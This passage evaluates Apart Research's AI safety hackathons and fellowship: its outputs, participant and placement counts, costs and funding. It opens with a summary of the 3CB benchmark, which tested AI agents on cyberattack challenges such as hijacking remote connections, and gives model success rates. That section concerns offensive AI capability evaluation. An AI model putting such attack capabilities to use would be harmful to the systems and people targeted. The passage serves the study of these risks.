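Apart's other widely cited benchmark doesn't seem to have started at a hackathon and may have been an in-house project from the start. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, Anurin, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Kran co-wrote the paper, and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety projects, supported the work with a grant. The team released it as a preprint, a paper made public without waiting for peer review. Apart's forum post about it received 9 points and no comments, so it got little public scrutiny there either.

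The benchmark has 15 challenges. In each one, an agent working through a text terminal in a closed test environment must find a hidden password, for example by taking over another user's connection to a remote machine. The challenges cover all 14 stages of an attack in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security professionals use widely, but they are a very small sample of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques it lists. Anurin and colleagues ran each of 14 models at least ten times on each challenge it attempted, using several agent setups. They counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded even once, because a determined attacker would keep trying.

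Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75 per cent and GPT-4o 73 per cent, according to Ng, Anurin and colleagues in the forum post. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, was close behind at 69 per cent. Only GPT-4o found a password stored in plain text in a long list of old commands, a task the authors had expected to be easy. GPT-4o's completion rate was about 25 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML than in JSON, another standard text format, so a test with only one set-up could have badly underestimated it.

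These results are for models from 2024, and newer models are far more capable. On Cybench, another hacking benchmark, the best scores rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that publicly available AI agents now let beginners do complex attack tasks that even fairly technical people couldn't manage with 2025 chatbots. A June 2026 survey, *LLM agents security duality*, still lists GPT-4o's 73 per cent as the best result on 3CB. That figure is lower than the score Apart itself reported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it is almost no use for judging current models.

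Ng, Anurin and colleagues wrote within weeks of the preprint that Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK government, had made their own software nearly obsolete. They also expected their challenges to look like toy tasks compared with real attacks.

### How many papers, and from how many weekends

In November 2025, Apart Research counted 22 peer-reviewed publications by its 105 fellows since the organisation began. In October 2026, its website gave "60+" under the heading "Publications in AI safety", without defining a publication or limiting the count to fellows.

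The October 2026 figure is nearly three times the November 2025 total of 22 peer-reviewed papers, but it probably also includes other kinds of work, such as preprints like 3CB, papers by staff or papers by former participants. Between June and November 2025, Apart's teams had one paper accepted for the main programme of NeurIPS and five for workshops there. At that pace, the total would have reached about 35 by October 2026, though Apart may have sped up since then, and it had five more papers under review in November. The 22 is the better measure of what the Fellowship has produced, though it's unclear how many of those were workshop papers.

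Most weekend reports have not become papers. Apart had received 485 reports by November 2025, so even if each of the 22 publications grew out of a different one, fewer than 5 per cent led to a publication. By October 2026 the total given on the website was more than 1,700 projects, and 60 publications would be about 3.5 per cent of that. This share is harder to interpret because recent projects may still become papers. The noise project took eighteen months to reach its final form, and about 70 per cent of the projects were less than a year old if both counts use the same definition.

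A weekend report can be useful without becoming a paper. In its appeal, Apart mentions a hackathon whose results fed into a report on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Apart also says participants created hundreds of tasks for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. These are Apart's own examples, but they fit what a weekend can reasonably produce, which is a first result or a set of test questions.

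Apart estimated in the same appeal that it costs about $5,000 to help one Fellowship participant turn a proposal into a conference paper, and about $12,500 to run a whole hackathon for more than 300 people. DarkBench and the noise paper both had extra authors and months of further experiments after the weekend, so neither shows what a hackathon produces in 48 hours. The weekend probably contributed the idea and the team. Tice wrote that the June 2024 hackathon was his first chance to lead an AI safety research project, and that he put the team together there in about 40 hours of work. All five team members were still authors when the final paper came out.

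## How many people the programmes reached and recruited

The total number of participants in Apart's hackathons grew from about 900 in 2023 to more than 8,700 in October 2026. All the counts in the table are Apart's own. The oldest is undated but probably from spring 2023, because its source describes the safety benchmarks hackathon, which Apart scheduled for 26 May, as upcoming.

| Date | Where the count appears | Hackathons | Participants | Projects |
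|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Apart Research, request for a programme manager | 13 | 900+ | 168 |
| About the end of 2023 | Apart Research, general funding request | 19 | 1,248 | 209 |
| About May 2025 | Apart Research, emergency appeal | 42 | 3,500+ | not given |
| November 2025 | Apart Research, appeal for donations | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 |
| About January 2026 | Meetup, group description | 55 "events" | 6,000+ | not given |
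| October 2026 | Apart Research, website | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ |

The project counts are hard to reconcile, because they reached only 485 in the first three years and then rose by about 1,215 in the last eleven months. Three hackathons in those months have public entry counts: 70 in January, 216 in June and 234 in September. About 700 projects remain unexplained. Apart held at least three other hackathons between November 2025 and April 2026, and those three would have to have averaged more than 230 entries to account for the rest. That's possible, and Apart may have held more hackathons, so much of the rise could be real.

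But Apart probably changed its definitions too. Between the end of 2023 and November 2025, it added almost 14 participants for every new project. After that it added only three per project, even though the September Sprint had about four sign-ups per entry and the January hackathon about seven participants per project. Apart may have left some entries out of the 485, or started counting participants more strictly.

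Until then at least, "participant" seems to have meant someone who signed up. In November 2025, Apart Research claimed more than 1,000 participants for a hackathon taking place that weekend, before it could have known how many would submit anything. The number of people who sign up can be much larger than the number who submit. A 2023 hackathon with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, had over 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions, according to Apart Research. If teams had three or four people each, about half of those who signed up submitted something. The totals may also count the same person again each time they join.

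### From sign-ups to jobs

By November 2025, 105 people had been fellows and 30 had gone on to what Apart calls placements, at more than 20 organisations. Thirty placements are 0.6 per cent of 5,000 participants. If the 485 reports came from teams of three or four, however, only about 1,500 to 1,900 people submitted one, and the placements are 1.5 to 2 per cent of that group.

These percentages aren't success rates, because Apart intends most people to stop after the weekend, and some of the 5,000 had joined too recently to have changed jobs. Apart also doesn't know what happened to most participants. In 2023, a donor called Yashvardhan Sharma suggested that it track their careers. Kran replied, in the comments on the request for a programme manager, that Apart hadn't had the capacity to follow everyone and that its data was "not comprehensive". Two years later, Apart wrote that it had tracked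 little about people at local sites, although organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported several career changes. More than 30 people have therefore probably moved into AI safety after a hackathon.

The number who moved because of a hackathon could still be lower than 30. People who spend a weekend on AI safety research are already interested in it, and some would have found a job in the field anyway. Apart also uses "placement" broadly. The list in its answer to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* includes people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and METR, but also at AIforAnimals, and at least four at one AI company, Martian.

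Around early 2024, a reviewer of one of Apart's funding requests asked how anyone could know that a participant who later got a research post at Oxford wouldn't have found something just as good without Apart. Apart replied that a peer-reviewed paper is nearly essential for most research careers, and that its fellows were less likely to produce one alone. Fellows had told Apart that their job interviews were mostly about their Apart projects, which somewhat supports the claim about careers. Apart's only evidence that fellows needed its help to write the paper was their own opinions, and it admitted that better evidence was "harder to come by".

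Apart could get better evidence from its own records. Judges score every entry, so it could compare the later careers of people on teams that narrowly qualified for the later stages with those of people on teams that narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest, so a large difference in how many found AI safety jobs would be fairly good evidence that the later stages help. This wouldn't measure the effect of the hackathon weekend, because both groups attended it.

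One of Apart Research's arguments for its model is that a weekend hackathon lets experienced scientists and engineers anywhere in the world try the work without leaving a job or moving to another country. Apart then selects people by what they produce instead of by their credentials, and a published paper can later give them a credential in the field if they have none. Apart has also argued that it meets so many people that it can find good researchers whom funders would otherwise miss.

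In 2025, Apart objected to the idea that it mainly serves undergraduates. It estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of participants were mid-career technical people, but said it could double-check the number. If the estimate is right, Apart is reaching people whom full-time programmes in London or Berkeley often can't, and a low rate of career changes matters less because those who do change careers bring more experience.

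### Three career changes

Sami Jawhar's case is the easiest to connect to a particular event. Apart Research says that a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics attended its March 2024 hackathon with METR and then joined METR's technical staff, largely because of the event. It didn't name him at first, but it later told the same story about Jawhar, who also worked on DarkBench. METR helped to run the hackathon, so his work there could plausibly have led to the job. His case doesn't fit Apart's argument about papers very well, because he got the job before DarkBench reached a conference.

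Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no experience of AI, became a research lead at Martian and also worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He produced five papers, won $90,000 in grants and called his time at Apart a "transformation". Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Apart Fellowship had saved him one and a half to two years. His estimate is unusual because it addresses what would have happened without Apart. It implies that he would have entered the field anyway, but later.

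These cases show that people can go from a hackathon or fellowship into serious AI safety work, even if they start with no background in AI. They can't show how often this happens, because Apart Research chose them from a list of its best cases. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and are likely to judge a programme favourably if it helped them for free.

People outside Apart have reported some smaller successes. Renan Araujo, who ran the Brazilian governance event in 2023, wrote on Apart Research's funding page that the event had drawn a former student back to AI governance. The student led a team, received an honorary prize and used the project to get into another research fellowship. Apart's list of placements wouldn't include a step like that, but it may be a more typical benefit of a good hackathon than a job at Anthropic.

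### What local organisers saw

Apart ran the Global South AI Safety Hackathon on 19–21 June 2026 with 17 hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, and two sets of organisers published detailed accounts of it. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) reports that 179 people applied for about 40 places. Gelves asked each applicant which problem they would work on and how they would start. He accepted around 60, of whom 33 came on the Friday and 25 submitted a report.

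The Bogotá hub did very well. Of the 216 projects submitted to the hackathon, 13 won a prize or an honourable mention, and four of those came from Bogotá. Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so scores are a fairer way to compare Bogotá with hubs elsewhere. Six of Bogotá's 11 projects scored in the top 20 per cent, compared with about two expected by chance. Gelves's selection probably explains much of this, since he could choose the most promising third of his applicants. It's unclear whether the mostly Colombian judges he recruited also scored projects from his own hub.

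*Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes hubs with more people but weaker results. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 took part: 44 in Mérida, 18 in Guadalajara and three online. They submitted 19 projects. One ranked in the top 20 per cent of the whole hackathon and four in the top half, where an average group of 19 would have nine or ten. Most participants were students or early in their careers, and none had done AI safety research before. Apart invited one of the teams to its Fellowship.

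The Mexican organisers concluded that prior experience had mattered less than they expected. Their results are weak evidence for this, because nobody at their hubs had research experience to compare with. Most people in Bogotá were new to AI safety research too, so the difference may have more to do with asking for a concrete idea before the weekend. Gelves thought the answers to this question predicted a project's quality better than credentials did, but he published no figures to test this.

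The Bogotá survey results are very positive, but the samples are small. Of the 16 people at the hub who answered Apart's survey after the event, 14 said they were now trying to move into AI safety. Even if nobody else at the hub was, that would be 14 of 33, or 42 per cent. Gelves advised readers to treat the result with caution. He had favoured applicants who already knew something about the field, and plans made just after an exciting weekend often come to nothing. Apart's 2023 surveys found a more modest change. On average, participants thought they were about 9 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety than before.

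The organisers reported several problems. In Bogotá, the opening talks were poorly received, and a strong participant left partly because he couldn't tell who would make a good teammate. The house had unreliable internet. Apart had told donors in 2025 that each hackathon team received $400 in free computing, but Gelves had no credits to give out, so participants paid for their own. The best technical mentors were available only online. In Mexico, many participants arrived expecting to build a product, as they would at an ordinary hackathon. Montalvo and colleagues noticed this during a three-hour practice round on the first day, early enough for mentors to steer the teams towards research.

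The Georgia Tech student group had a similar problem in 2024, when it added an AI safety track to the university's general AI hackathon. Apart supported the track and ran a workshop for it, though the event wasn't an Apart hub. About 350 people attended the hackathon, and 16 teams entered the safety track. Yixiong wrote in *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* that only six of their projects were solid and relevant, because teams could enter the same project in as many tracks as they liked. The main organisers showed little interest in the safety track, and participants complained that talks took time away from their projects. Yixiong thought a stronger presence at the venue could have doubled the number of solid entries. Submission counts can therefore overstate how much safety research people did, although entries to Apart's own hackathons are less likely to be off topic.

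Weak follow-up is the most important problem in the accounts from 2026. By late July, about a month after the weekend, the Bogotá group had held a picnic and one-to-one conversations and was sharing opportunities on WhatsApp, while Gelves waited for Apart to choose who would continue. He had a full-time job and did all this unpaid, and he wrote that the hub was limited more by his lack of time than by a lack of money or talent. He was asking for funding to do the work full-time, so he had a reason to stress this. But the Mexican hubs also relied on volunteers, and Apart keeps its Discord server quiet between events. Georgia Tech found one inexpensive solution, giving its winning teams automatic places on the student group's fellowship the following spring.

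### What the programmes cost

The Bogotá hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee, and Apart paid about $3,030 of the total. The Mexican hubs cost about $35 per person because universities and a state government provided free rooms. Neither figure includes the organisers' time or the prizes, judging and website that Apart paid for centrally.

In November 2025, Apart Research estimated that a hackathon cost $12,500, which comes to about $42 per participant if "participant" means a sign-up. It also estimated that a place in the Studio cost about $1,000 and a fellow $5,000. A year earlier, it had given figures of as little as $30 per hackathon participant and about $3,000 per fellow, though the $3,000 covered only direct costs. Some hackathon grants have been much larger than the 2025 estimate. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended two grants totalling $130,050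 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 each. These grants probably covered more staff time than Apart's later estimate did.

The cost per placement is much higher than any of these. Apart Research raised about $680,000 in the year before its 2025 appeal, which is about $23,000 for each of the 30 placements known by that November. The full cost was higher because Apart had been spending money since 2022, but some of the money paid for research, and Apart doesn't know about every placement. Even $50,000 might be a good price for recruiting an experienced researcher who would otherwise have worked on something else, but a poor one for recruiting someone who was about to enter the field anyway.

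Some of Apart's supporters had doubts about its work. Araujo gave about $5,000 in 2023 because he thought the hackathons were good at finding talent, but he was less sure about the quality of the research and wondered whether Apart focused too much on publishing it. Kran replied on Apart Research's funding page that judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by the quality, and that writing for a deadline and peer review was an underrated way to train researchers. The reviewer in early 2024 asked whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient. Apart Research answered that funders wouldn't know about many of the people it finds. This is a good answer for someone like Quirke, but less so for people who already have contacts in the field.

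Apart also received $59,000 in 2024 from ACX Grants, the grants programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *ACX Grants Results 2024*, Scott (2024) joked that after this grant he would stick to his rule against funding alignment projects.

Around May 2025, Apart Research asked the public for $954,800 to cover twelve months, mostly to pay eight staff. Its funding would run out in June. It needed at least $238,700 to keep the research and events going for three months, and with only $120,000 it would have had to cut staff and all its programmes. A forum user who had taken part in a hackathon and given about $300 the previous December asked why Apart had no reserves and whether it had lost a major funder or grown too fast.

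Replying to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart mainly blamed a rejection by the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Apart had been confident of a grant because it had done better than expected with the last one, but the fund was itself short of money. When another reader asked whether Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, Apart said it hadn't, but that Open Philanthropy's grants had always been a small part of Apart's budget and it was hard to understand why they hadn't grown. Apart thought it should have paid more attention to its funders' finances and met them in person more often in San Francisco and London.

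Apart also argued that funders' rejections are weak evidence of an idea's value, since many early investors turned down Airbnb and Amazon. This argument is weak because investors also turn down many bad ideas. Apart had better evidence in its report that the person handling its application at the Long-Term Future Fund had rated it second among all their applications. Only Apart's account of the rating is public, but if it is accurate, the rejection was mostly about money.

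Apart Research survived on a smaller scale. In November 2025, it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the appeal's budget, and said it couldn't support all the qualified people who applied.
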